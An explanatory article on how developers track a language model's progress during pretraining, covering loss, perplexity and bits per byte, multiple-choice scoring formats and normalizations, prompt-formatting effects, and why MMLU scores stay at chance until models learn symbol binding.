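# Measuring a language model's progress during pretraining: loss, benchmark scores, and knowledge hidden by invalid answers

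## What is measured while a language model is pretrained?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Developers build one in two broad phases. During pretraining, a neural network processes a very large collection of web pages, papers, books and computer code, and an optimizer adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the text better. During post-training, developers train the network further on example answers, preferences or rewards until it follows instructions.

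Most of the time and money spent on training a language model goes to the work before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work took about 47 of 56 days for the larger of its two openly documented models. A team that discovers a fault only at the end has already spent most of its budget, so developers measure the model's progress throughout. They rely mainly on the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, and on benchmark scores, which measure how well it answers fixed sets of questions.

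### Tokens, checkpoints and stages

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. A token may be a whole common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a token at around four bytes, which is around four characters in plain English. At every position in the text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually does. Almost everything the model learns in pretraining comes from this task, which is called next-token prediction.

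At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the optimizer changes the weights a little. The learning rate controls the size of the change and follows a schedule. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. They raised the learning rate to its peak over the first 667 steps, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. Every 100 steps they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that anyone can load and test as a model. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run was saved while the weight changes were still fairly large, so it differs somewhat from the model the developers would have had if they had planned to stop there.

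Larger projects change the data as well as the learning rate during training. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. Next came midtraining, a short stage of 100 billion tokens of selected text rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. They then trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the model could handle long inputs. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) chose a different order, with the long documents before midtraining.

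These stages produce a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a bare quiz question, it may produce the answer or more quiz questions, because web pages contain lists of them. An instruction-tuned model, the product of post-training, treats the same question as a request. The distinction is not always sharp, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining data.

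Testers use a few-shot prompt to get a base model to answer questions in the expected form. They write several solved examples in a fixed layout, then add the new question in the same layout with the answer left blank. The examples make an answer of the same kind the most likely continuation, without changing the model's weights.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the benchmark that appears most often in this field. It has about 14,000 questions in 57 academic subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, according to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to training models. Each question has four options, labeled A to D, so random guessing scores about 25%. Testers usually put five solved examples before each question.

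### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

For a text of N tokens, the per-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69 nats, and one at 1% adds 4.6. The Open-1B vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of ln 128,256, or 11.8 nats. Donaghy and colleagues measured the loss on held-out text, which was not in the training data, and it fell from 6.59 to 2.58 over the run.

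Perplexity is the loss L on another scale, e raised to the power of L. Open-1B's perplexity fell from about 730 to about 13, so by the end the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The Portuguese-language model in *Manacá-1B* (2026) finished at 2.07 nats, a perplexity of 7.96. Its lower perplexity does not make it the better model, because the two losses come from different languages and different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into short pieces lowers the average loss because many of the pieces are easy to predict.

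The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which belongs to the text and stays the same whatever the tokenizer does:

bits per byte = L ÷ (bytes per token × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts nats to bits. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and an average of 4.5 bytes per token uses 2.0 ÷ (4.5 × 0.693) = 0.64 bits per byte. A second model with a loss of 2.2 nats per token and an average of 5.2 bytes per token uses 0.61. The second model looks worse per token, with a perplexity of 9.0 against 7.4, but it compresses text better. With a standard coding algorithm, it would compress a megabyte of text to about 76 kilobytes, and the first model would compress it to about 80. Some papers, including *zip2zip* (2025), instead report byte-level perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the bits per byte.

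Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. An untrained model scores best on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000, while the best size is 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. On MMLU, an untrained model's bits per byte on the correct letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on vocabulary size, while its accuracy stayed at 22.95%, the share of questions whose first option is correct. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that no metric can give all untrained models the same score, give identical predictions identical scores, and give its best score only to the true distribution. A metric that scored all untrained models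 equally would therefore lack at least one of the other two properties.

The difference between per-token loss and bits per byte matters when someone compares models that use different tokenizers. Within a single run the tokenizer never changes, so on a fixed text bits per byte is the per-token loss times a constant.

### Why developers watch the loss

The loss costs next to nothing. The optimizer needs it anyway to adjust the weights, so every step yields a fresh value. It also averages over a great deal of evidence. For most of the Open-1B run a batch held 4.7 million tokens, each of them a graded prediction, where the whole of MMLU offers 14,000 graded answers. Held-out loss takes extra computation, but only a pass over a fixed text, with no prompt to design and no answer to extract. Donaghy and colleagues give both series:

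| Tokens seen (billions) | Training loss (mean over 2,000 steps) | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.46 | 3.09 |
| 50 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 2.70 |
| 150 | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| 200 | 2.61 | 2.63 |
| 300 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| 400 | 2.60 | 2.58 |

The training loss fluctuates after 150 billion tokens because the mix of text in the batches varies. The loss on held-out text, which is the same at every measurement, only falls. Donaghy and colleagues found that this held-out loss roughly follows the power law 3.44 × T^−0.05, where T is the number of training tokens in billions, so each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 3.4%. They judge progress by the held-out loss and use the training loss only to watch for instability.

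It works well for that purpose because the curve is so regular that any disturbance stands out. During the Manacá-1B run, the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, mostly stayed near 0.10 but jumped at times, once to 24.5. Each jump came with a brief spike in the training loss, and the run recovered within a step or two.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that 1% of the tokens in a text state facts, such as the year in a sentence about a treaty, and that training lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 2. The probability of the right token rises twentyfold, from 0.7% to 13.5%, but the average loss falls by only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats. Open-1B's held-out loss fell by the same amount between 200 and 300 billion tokens, but the average alone doesn't show whether the drop came from a large gain on facts or from a 3% rise in the probability of every token.

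The figures in that example are invented, but real losses do behave unevenly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens of a fixed validation text through the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss sat on a plateau, dropped within a short stretch of training and then sat on a lower plateau. They described each with an S-shaped curve,

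loss at step t ≈ final level + drop × (1 − σ(λ(t − τ)))

where σ is the logistic function, τ the moment at the middle of the drop and λ its steepness. The same token dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, and different tokens dropped at very different points, many early and ever fewer later on. Wang, Yang and colleagues then gave every token the same shape of drop and kept only the differences in timing. The sum still closely matched the rate at which the overall loss fell. So the smooth curve that developers watch is largely a pile of small steps taken at different times.

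A token becoming more predictable doesn't necessarily mean the model has gained knowledge, since it may have picked up a grammatical pattern or a stock phrase. Some tokens in the study became easier to predict and then harder again. The study's authors also acknowledge that the curve is a convenient description of noisy data.

The choice of text also distorts the average loss. Hugging Face points out in its guide that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on general web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. Hugging Face adds that changes affecting only mathematics or reasoning can "get washed away in the average loss".

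### What runs at every step and what runs at intervals

Developers therefore also test checkpoints on benchmarks, though far less often. For example, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, logged the validation loss of Guide Labs' Steerling-8B model continuously over 1.2 trillion tokens. Every 50 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint and ran five benchmarks, including MMLU, along with four measures of interpretability. This gave them about two dozen results per benchmark for the entire run.

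The validation loss held steady in the second half of the run, but those few readings showed that MMLU peaked around the midpoint and then lost roughly a quarter of its peak value. Madsen and colleagues expected some of the worrying signs to fade and let the run finish. Afterwards they traced the decline to their training method. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens rather than to predict the next one. The share of masked tokens had climbed too high, a problem that cannot occur in a next-token model.

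To repair the model, Madsen and colleagues trained the final checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens, once with heavy masking and once with a uniform spread of masking levels. It scored 28.0% on MMLU after heavy masking and 41.6% after uniform masking. Both versions were trained on the same mixture of text, so differences in the facts available cannot explain the gap, and at least part of the earlier decline was probably not due to lost knowledge. The tests run during training included no mathematics or code, so Madsen and colleagues learned only at the end that the model was weak in both.

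Benchmarks are run at intervals mainly because they take more work than measuring loss. Each run involves loading a checkpoint, giving it thousands of prompts and scoring the answers, preferably without delaying training. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes using a separate cluster for this while the main run continued. It also reports from experience that a falling benchmark score usually indicates a fault in the data and seldom recovers. Steerling-8B's score fell for a different reason and later recovered.

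Developers also use benchmark scores to make expensive decisions. The developers in *No Second Run* (2026) stopped two pilot runs early and revised their recipe after each. They compared runs at equal amounts of training. After one trillion tokens, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the main run. Hugging Face restarted training its SmolLM3 model after a trillion tokens. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the company's guide, the model had fallen short of expectations because the processors all shared one random seed when each should have had its own. The reset and debugging took 46,080 GPU hours, a sixth of what the main run used.

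### Two separate problems

Benchmark scores may deserve less of this trust than the decisions suggest. Open-1B finished training with a held-out loss of 2.58 and scored 25.9% on MMLU, which is about chance. Donaghy and colleagues compared it with OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI that had trained on ten times as many tokens and scored 26.9%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write a short factual answer, OLMo 2 1B scored 50.1 and Open-1B scored 30.0. OLMo 2 1B has evidently learned many more facts, but this difference barely shows in the MMLU scores.

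A benchmark score can fail to reflect a model's ability during pretraining for two reasons. First, the score may not follow changes in ability, because the questions are far too hard for a model at this stage or because chance differences between checkpoints obscure a real gain. Easier questions, or more of them, can help. Second, the answer format may hide an ability the model already has. A model can give the right answer's wording a high probability and still be unable to pick the letter that stands for it, or it can write a correct answer in a form that the scoring program cannot read. More questions in the same format won't reveal this ability, so developers have to ask in a different way.

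## How is an unfinished model scored on a benchmark?

A base model only assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, so a benchmark score depends on a rule that turns those probabilities into an answer. Developers can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the answer texts, or let the model write freely and have a program extract the answer from the output.

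The question "What home entertainment equipment requires cable?" can show why the choice matters. Suppose the options are A. radio, B. desk, C. television and D. compact disc player, and C is correct. All the log-probabilities for this question are made up. The closer a log-probability is to 0, the more likely the text.

### Three ways to get an answer

In label-based scoring, the prompt contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", usually after a few solved examples in the same layout. The evaluation program looks up the probability of each letter as the next token and picks the highest:

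predicted letter = argmax over t in {A, B, C, D} of P(t | prompt)

Here argmax means "the item with the highest value". Suppose a checkpoint gives A −1.20, B −1.60, C −1.35 and D −1.45. The program records A (radio), which is wrong. This method needs only one pass through the model per question and produces no text to interpret.

Sequence-based scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The program attaches each answer text in turn after "Answer:" and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

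score(option) = Σ ln p(token j of the option | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

Suppose the same checkpoint gives television −2.9, radio −4.0, compact disc player −8.2 and desk −8.4. The program records television, which is correct. The task is close to pretraining because the model only has to continue a text. However, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES* that the format can't properly handle an option like "none of the above", which makes no sense when the model hasn't seen the other options.

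In generative scoring, the model writes a continuation, and a program extracts an answer and compares it with the reference. Evaluators of base models often use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose that after the same prompt without options, "TV" has a log-probability of −1.2 and "television" has one of −2.9. The model writes "TV" and then generates another question. The program searches the text for one of the four options, finds none and records an invalid output, which usually counts as a wrong answer.

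So the same weights produce a wrong answer, a right answer and no answer. Before training ends, models often choose the wrong letter but the right text. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format*, note that many small models and models without instruction tuning struggle to give the correct letter even when they can select the correct text. Connecting the letter to the text is a separate skill called symbol binding.

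A mixed format shows the options but scores the full answer texts. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, an online discussion, the Hugging Face team behind the FineWeb dataset said this format generally did worse than either standard format.

### Why free-form answers are hard to check

"TV" is a correct answer, and a person would accept it at once. But the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two wordings are equivalent are language models themselves. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of evaluation. Multiple-choice formats avoid it by restricting the possible answers. Human graders can recognize equivalent wordings, but they are slow, expensive and fallible.

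Developers of strong base models nevertheless rely heavily on generated answers. In *InfiX-V1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of a 209-billion-parameter model on 23 benchmarks. For most, the model wrote an answer and a program extracted it by fixed rules. For code, the program ran the model's code against tests. Only HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, was scored using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer texts.

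Such a setup is designed mainly to make the answer easy to find. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each of the five solved examples ends with "the answer is" and a letter in parentheses. The program stops the model when the model begins a new question or reaches 1,024 tokens. Wu and colleagues also varied the reasoning in their solved mathematics examples, because a base model that sees the same solution path several times tends to repeat it.

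### Competing wordings

Sequence-based scoring avoids extraction, but the wording still affects the result. The checkpoint gives "TV" a probability of 30% and "television" 5.5%. The two wordings total more than 35%, but the score counts only the 5.5% for "television". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem after the surface forms, or wordings, that compete for a limited amount of probability. In its main example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another example, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the correct option was reworded as "U.S. of A."

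A raw score also favors short options, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose the correct option were "television set" instead of "television", and the extra word lowered the score by 1.6 to −4.5. That is below radio's −4.0, so the same checkpoint would now get the question wrong.

Evaluators use three main corrections, called normalizations:

- per token: ln P(option | prompt) ÷ number of tokens in the option
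- per character: ln P(option | prompt) ÷ number of characters in the option
- against an unconditional baseline: ln P(option | prompt) − ln P(option | "Answer:" alone)

The baseline measures how likely the option is without the question, so subtracting it shows how much more likely the question made the option. A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" is then no longer penalized just for being rare. Computing the baseline takes an additional pass through the model for each option.

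Applied to the cable question, with made-up baselines, the corrections give these scores:

| Answer text | Raw | Per token | Per character | Against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| radio | −4.0 | −4.00 | −0.80 | 5.0 |
| desk | −8.4 | −8.40 | −2.10 | 0.9 |
| compact disc player | −8.2 | −2.73 | −0.43 | 5.7 |
| television | −2.9 | −2.90 | −0.29 | 5.9 |
| television set (alternative wording) | −4.5 | −2.25 | −0.32 | 6.1 |

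If the correct option reads "television set", it gets the highest score under all three corrections. But if it reads "television", the compact disc player gets the highest per-token score. The word "compact" is very unlikely here, but "disc" and "player" are almost certain to follow it, which raises the average. Per-token scores also depend on how the tokenizer splits the words. According to *multiple choice normalization*, a note from EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used evaluation program, the program omits per-token scores for that reason and divides by bytes instead. In plain English text, each character is one byte.

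No correction is best everywhere. Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on the largest GPT-3 model, with no solved examples in the prompt (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
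| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, correcting for the baseline raises GPT-3's score from slightly above chance to well above it. The correct answers tend to be unlikely phrases. When Holtzman and colleagues ranked the options by baseline probability alone, ignoring the question, the model scored 10.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, the same correction gives a score four points below the raw score and 24 below the per-token average.

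### More probability on the options, but no more right answers

If probability leaks away to wordings that aren't on the list, an obvious remedy is to show the model the list. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They measured the total probability on the listed options:

mass = Σ P(option | prompt), summed over all options

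Competing wordings can account for at most 1 − mass of the probability, so they can't change the answer when 1 − mass is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, only 10% is left. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would rise to 45% and still lose.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. With lettered options and one solved example, the probability mass on the answer choices rose to nearly 100% for every model, but accuracy didn't always rise. OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model called curie, both base models, did best when the mass was lowest. On MMLU, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy across prompts was −0.84 for both. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, it was 1.00 and 0.98.

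This is because accuracy depends only on which option is most probable, and the mass on the options can rise without changing their order. In the cable example, the four letters hold 99.7% of the probability but the top letter is wrong, while the four answer texts hold 7.4% and the top text is right. Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured the effects of the question and the options separately. Averaged over the models on MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the mass from 0% to 67% but left accuracy near chance. Adding the question raised the mass by only about 3 percentage points but accuracy by about 12.

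They concluded that evaluators should score base models on answer texts, leave the options out of the prompt, and normalize the scores. This worked for the base models they tested, but stronger ones behave differently. Biderman and colleagues scored five base models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. Falcon-7B got 40.2% with answer texts and 25.9% with letters, while Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, got 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters. Mistral's lead was about 10 points with answer texts and more than 46 with letters.

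### Measuring how close an answer is

Accuracy scores each question 0 or 1, which discards most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose three successive checkpoints give the right answer, "television", log-probabilities of −6.0, −4.8 and −2.9, while "radio" stays at −4.0. The third checkpoint scores 1. The first two both score 0, even though the second gives "television" more than three times the probability that the first did.

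Continuous measures record such changes. The simplest is the probability of the correct answer, which rises from 0.25% to 0.82% and then 5.5%. Some evaluators divide this probability by the total probability of all the options, which gives the correct answer's share, about 75% at the last checkpoint.

Probability alone can be misleading, because the wrong answers may gain too. If "radio" had risen to −2.5 at the last checkpoint, "television" would have become much more likely and still lost. The margin takes this into account:

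margin = ln P(correct option) − highest ln P(wrong option)

With "radio" fixed at −4.0, the margin rises from −2.0 to −0.8 and then to +1.1. Its sign shows whether the answer counts as right or wrong under raw accuracy, and its size shows how far the model is from changing that result.

Bits per byte can also apply to the reference answer alone instead of a whole text:

bits per byte of the answer = −ln P(answer | prompt) ÷ (bytes in the answer × ln 2)

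"Television" has ten bytes, so the last checkpoint scores 2.9 ÷ (10 × 0.693) = 0.42 bits per byte, down from 0.87 at the first. This is the per-character score with the sign reversed and the unit changed from nats to bits. It can be calculated without wrong options, so developers can use it for short factual answers, worked maths solutions and code. But it depends on the exact wording of the reference. A checkpoint that moves probability from "television" to "TV" gets a worse score, even though it may have lost no knowledge.

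### A common standard and its price

Two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because evaluators have so many choices in how they test a model. Gu and colleagues collected examples, including scores on ARC-Challenge. One public leaderboard, which used answer texts, gave Llama 2 13B 59.4% and Llama 3 8B 60.2%. Published scores that used answer letters were 67.6% and 78.6% for the same models, a gap of 11 points instead of 0.8.

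OLMES, the standard from Gu and colleagues, covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each, it fixes the questions, the exact prompt, five hand-picked solved examples and the normalization to use when scoring answer texts. It uses a fixed sample of 1,000 questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500, except MMLU, where it keeps all 14,042. Gu and colleagues chose the normalizations by comparing four methods, including no correction, on 15 base models. They use the baseline correction for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, where options often contain unusual phrases, and the per-character score for five others, including MMLU. The other two need no correction, because BoolQ has only the answers "yes" and "no", and WinoGrande, which asks who or what a sentence refers to, has the same scored text for every option, with only the words before it changing.

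OLMES also requires evaluators to score every model both with letters and with answer texts, and to report the higher result, because neither format alone works well for both weak and strong models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance with letters but above chance with answer texts. Strong models scored much higher with letters. Llama 3 70B, for example, reached 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts.

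Reporting each model's score from its better format mixes two different tasks in a single column of results. On MMLU, StableLM2 1.6B scores 40.4% and OLMo 7B scores 40.5%. The first score comes from choosing a letter when the prompt lists all the options, the second from rating each answer text without the alternatives in the prompt. Gu and colleagues mark the format of each score, but the near-tie doesn't mean that the two models have equal knowledge. If the better format changes partway through a training run, the reported curve switches from one task to the other, and part of any later rise may come from the model getting better at answering with letters.

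Keeping the higher of two scores also biases the result slightly upward. A model that guesses at random on OpenBookQA's 500 questions averages 25% in each format, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the two results are independent, the higher one averages about 26%.

### Which tasks suit which format

The best format depends on the task as well as on the strength of the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. Average accuracy (in %) was:

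| Benchmark | Letters | Answer texts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Scoring the answer letters works better for exam-style questions, many of which ask "which of the following" and make little sense without the options. Scoring the answer texts works better when the model has to continue a passage, as it does in pretraining. This pattern held for nearly all the models.

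The sizes of the gaps are less certain. Lee and colleagues used the per-token score for every benchmark. On OpenBookQA, using that score had lowered GPT-3's result by 14 points compared with the baseline method, so it may account for part of the 30-point gap there. Solved examples also narrow the gaps, though even ten often didn't eliminate them. In Gu and colleagues' tests with five examples, the strongest models did about as well with letters as with answer texts on HellaSwag. All 22 models had finished pretraining, whereas a checkpoint that can't yet use letters will score near chance with them on MMLU too, regardless of which format works better later in training.

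Lee and colleagues then tried to choose the format separately for each question. Handwritten rules, such as using answer texts whenever an option completes the question as a sentence, lowered scores on most benchmarks, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. A small classifier trained on the models' successes and failures raised scores by an average of 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered them by 1.2 on MMLU.

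They interpret these gains as ability that a fixed format had hidden, but the gains may instead come from leaked answers. Their description lists "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the correct answer, the classifier could learn which format biases the model toward the first option and which toward the second, then pick the format that favors the correct one. The smallest Qwen model went from 52.9% to 81.2% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Such a leak explains a jump that large more easily than hidden skill does.

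### Spaces and separators

Even after the format is chosen, small details of the prompt can change a score. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for a space followed by "D". If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the natural next token is the one with the space. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a trailing space, the model has to continue with the bare letter, and this split is rare in its training data.

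*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared prompts with and without the trailing space on 15 models, including base models. On MMLU, the trailing space lowered accuracy for every model, usually by less than two and a half points. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% without it and 61.5% with it. The space also changed which model scored highest, with Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct by 83.2% to 82.6% without it and behind by 81.9% to 82.3% with it. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy differed by more than 11 points. OLMES avoids the mismatch by putting a space before each letter in the list of options, so that each letter is the same token in the list and in the answer.

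The character that separates the solved examples can affect the score far more. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols in place of the usual line break in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. MMLU accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o's score ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

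These differences are between the best and worst separators, and few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, so most of them lowered its score much less than the worst one did. The ordinary line break was among the better choices, and telling the model which separator to expect helped. Su and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, so the size of the effect on unfinished base models is unknown.

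Wu and colleagues end every test question in exactly the same way as the questions in the solved examples, use the tested model's tokenizer to check the point where the prompt meets the answer, and keep the prompt unchanged from one checkpoint to the next. A change in score then can't come from a change in the prompt, though a later checkpoint may still score higher because it handles that particular prompt better.

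## Why do multiple-choice scores stay at chance and then rise suddenly?

Even with a fixed prompt, an MMLU score can stay at chance for much of a training run and then climb. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, through pretraining. Its accuracy stayed near 25% until about 400 billion tokens when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but improved from early in the run when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Later the text score levelled off and the letter score rose above it.

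Smaller models can stay at chance for longer. According to TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective on a competition to design better early tests, models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored around 25% (chance) on standard MMLU during their first 200 billion tokens. The larger models didn't reliably beat the smaller ones.

Many developers instead use MMLU-Var, a version of MMLU with sequence-based scoring of the answer texts. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on another Allen Institute model, used it in pretraining experiments because it gives a signal earlier. In a working note from that project, *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 28.6 on MMLU-Var with an older data mix and 30.9 with a newer one. After longer training, the scores were 30.3 and 33.2. The note omits the letter scores because they were "basically noise". MMLU-Var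 separated the two mixes, but all four scores are less than nine points above chance. These models could therefore answer few of the questions in either format.

A score can jump while knowledge grows slowly. Suppose a checkpoint can pick the right answer text on 40% of the questions but can't connect any text to its letter, so it guesses a letter and scores 25%. A later checkpoint picks the right text on 46% and connects every text to its letter, so it scores 46%. The score has risen by 21 points, 15 of which would have appeared even if the model had learned no new facts.

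### Connecting an answer to its letter

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate called the ability to link each answer option to its letter "multiple choice symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it chose A. When they reversed the order, it chose A again, although A now stood for French beans.

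To measure the skill, they asked each question with the options in every possible order and recorded which text the model chose each time. The score is the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. With four options there are 24 orders, so a model that always answers A picks each text six times and scores 25%, while a model that picks the same text in every order scores 100%. On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. The largest InstructGPT model and Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on instructions and on code respectively, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

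This score measures consistency, so a model that always picks the same wrong text also gets 100%. The score still partly depends on knowledge, because a model that hasn't learned the answer has no preferred text, and a slight preference for one letter can decide its choice.

Robinson and colleagues also compared accuracy on OpenBookQA in both formats. For the answer texts, the table gives the best of three ways of scoring them (accuracy in %):

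| Model | Answer texts | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 |

InstructGPT scores one point higher than GPT-3 when the models rate answer texts and 36 points higher when they answer with letters. Its further training can't have added much elementary science, or the text score would have risen more. But symbol binding alone doesn't explain why its letter score is 19 points above its text score. When the prompt lists the options, the model can also compare them, which it can't do when it rates each text separately.

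Robinson and colleagues suspected that models learn symbol binding from code, because programs often refer to items by a key or a position in a list. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2. Size also seems to matter, since the smaller InstructGPT model stayed near 25% too.

### A test that needs no knowledge

On a science question, a wrong letter may come from ignorance or from poor symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) removed the first possibility by putting the answer in the prompt. A typical item is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow and three other colors as options A to D. Without the options, every model in the study wrote the right color every time, so any errors with letters came from the format. The researchers put the right color in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that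 always answers A scores 25%.

On this task, the accuracy of OLMo 0724 7B, a base model, went from near chance at 80,000 training steps to nearly 100% at 100,000. Some checkpoints that did well on the task still did badly on harder benchmarks. The OLMo 7B models train on about four million tokens per step, so 100,000 steps is about 400 billion tokens. The slightly earlier OLMo-7B-0424 began to improve on MMLU with letters at that point in its training. The runs are separate, but the match suggests that the MMLU score rose when the model learned to use the letters.

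The skill kept improving after accuracy reached its ceiling. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the right letter first by a small margin. It put nearly all its probability on that letter only much later.

Good symbol binding doesn't guarantee a good letter score on other tasks. Many finished models in the study were almost perfect on the color task but far from perfect on MMLU and HellaSwag. Lee and colleagues add that symbol binding can't explain why models that bind well still do better with answer texts than with letters on some benchmarks, such as HellaSwag.

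### Choosing first, then finding the letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked for the layer that determines which letter a fully trained model outputs. They ran a question twice, with the right answer at A and then at B. During the A run, they replaced the model's internal state at one layer with the state from the B run. If the output changed from A to B, the state at that layer determined the letter. In OLMo 7B Instruct, the change occurred at layer 24 of 32, and a single attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier in the prompt) produced it. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the letters' scores.

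When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the model at first favored A, B, C or D, although none of these was in the prompt. It switched to the right label only at layer 29. So the model hasn't learned a fully general rule for reading labels, and part of what it has learned is to start answers with the usual letters.

Those experiments examined the last position of the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined earlier positions in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to predict which option the model would choose. The probes could already predict the choice right after the last option, before the prompt reached "Answer:".

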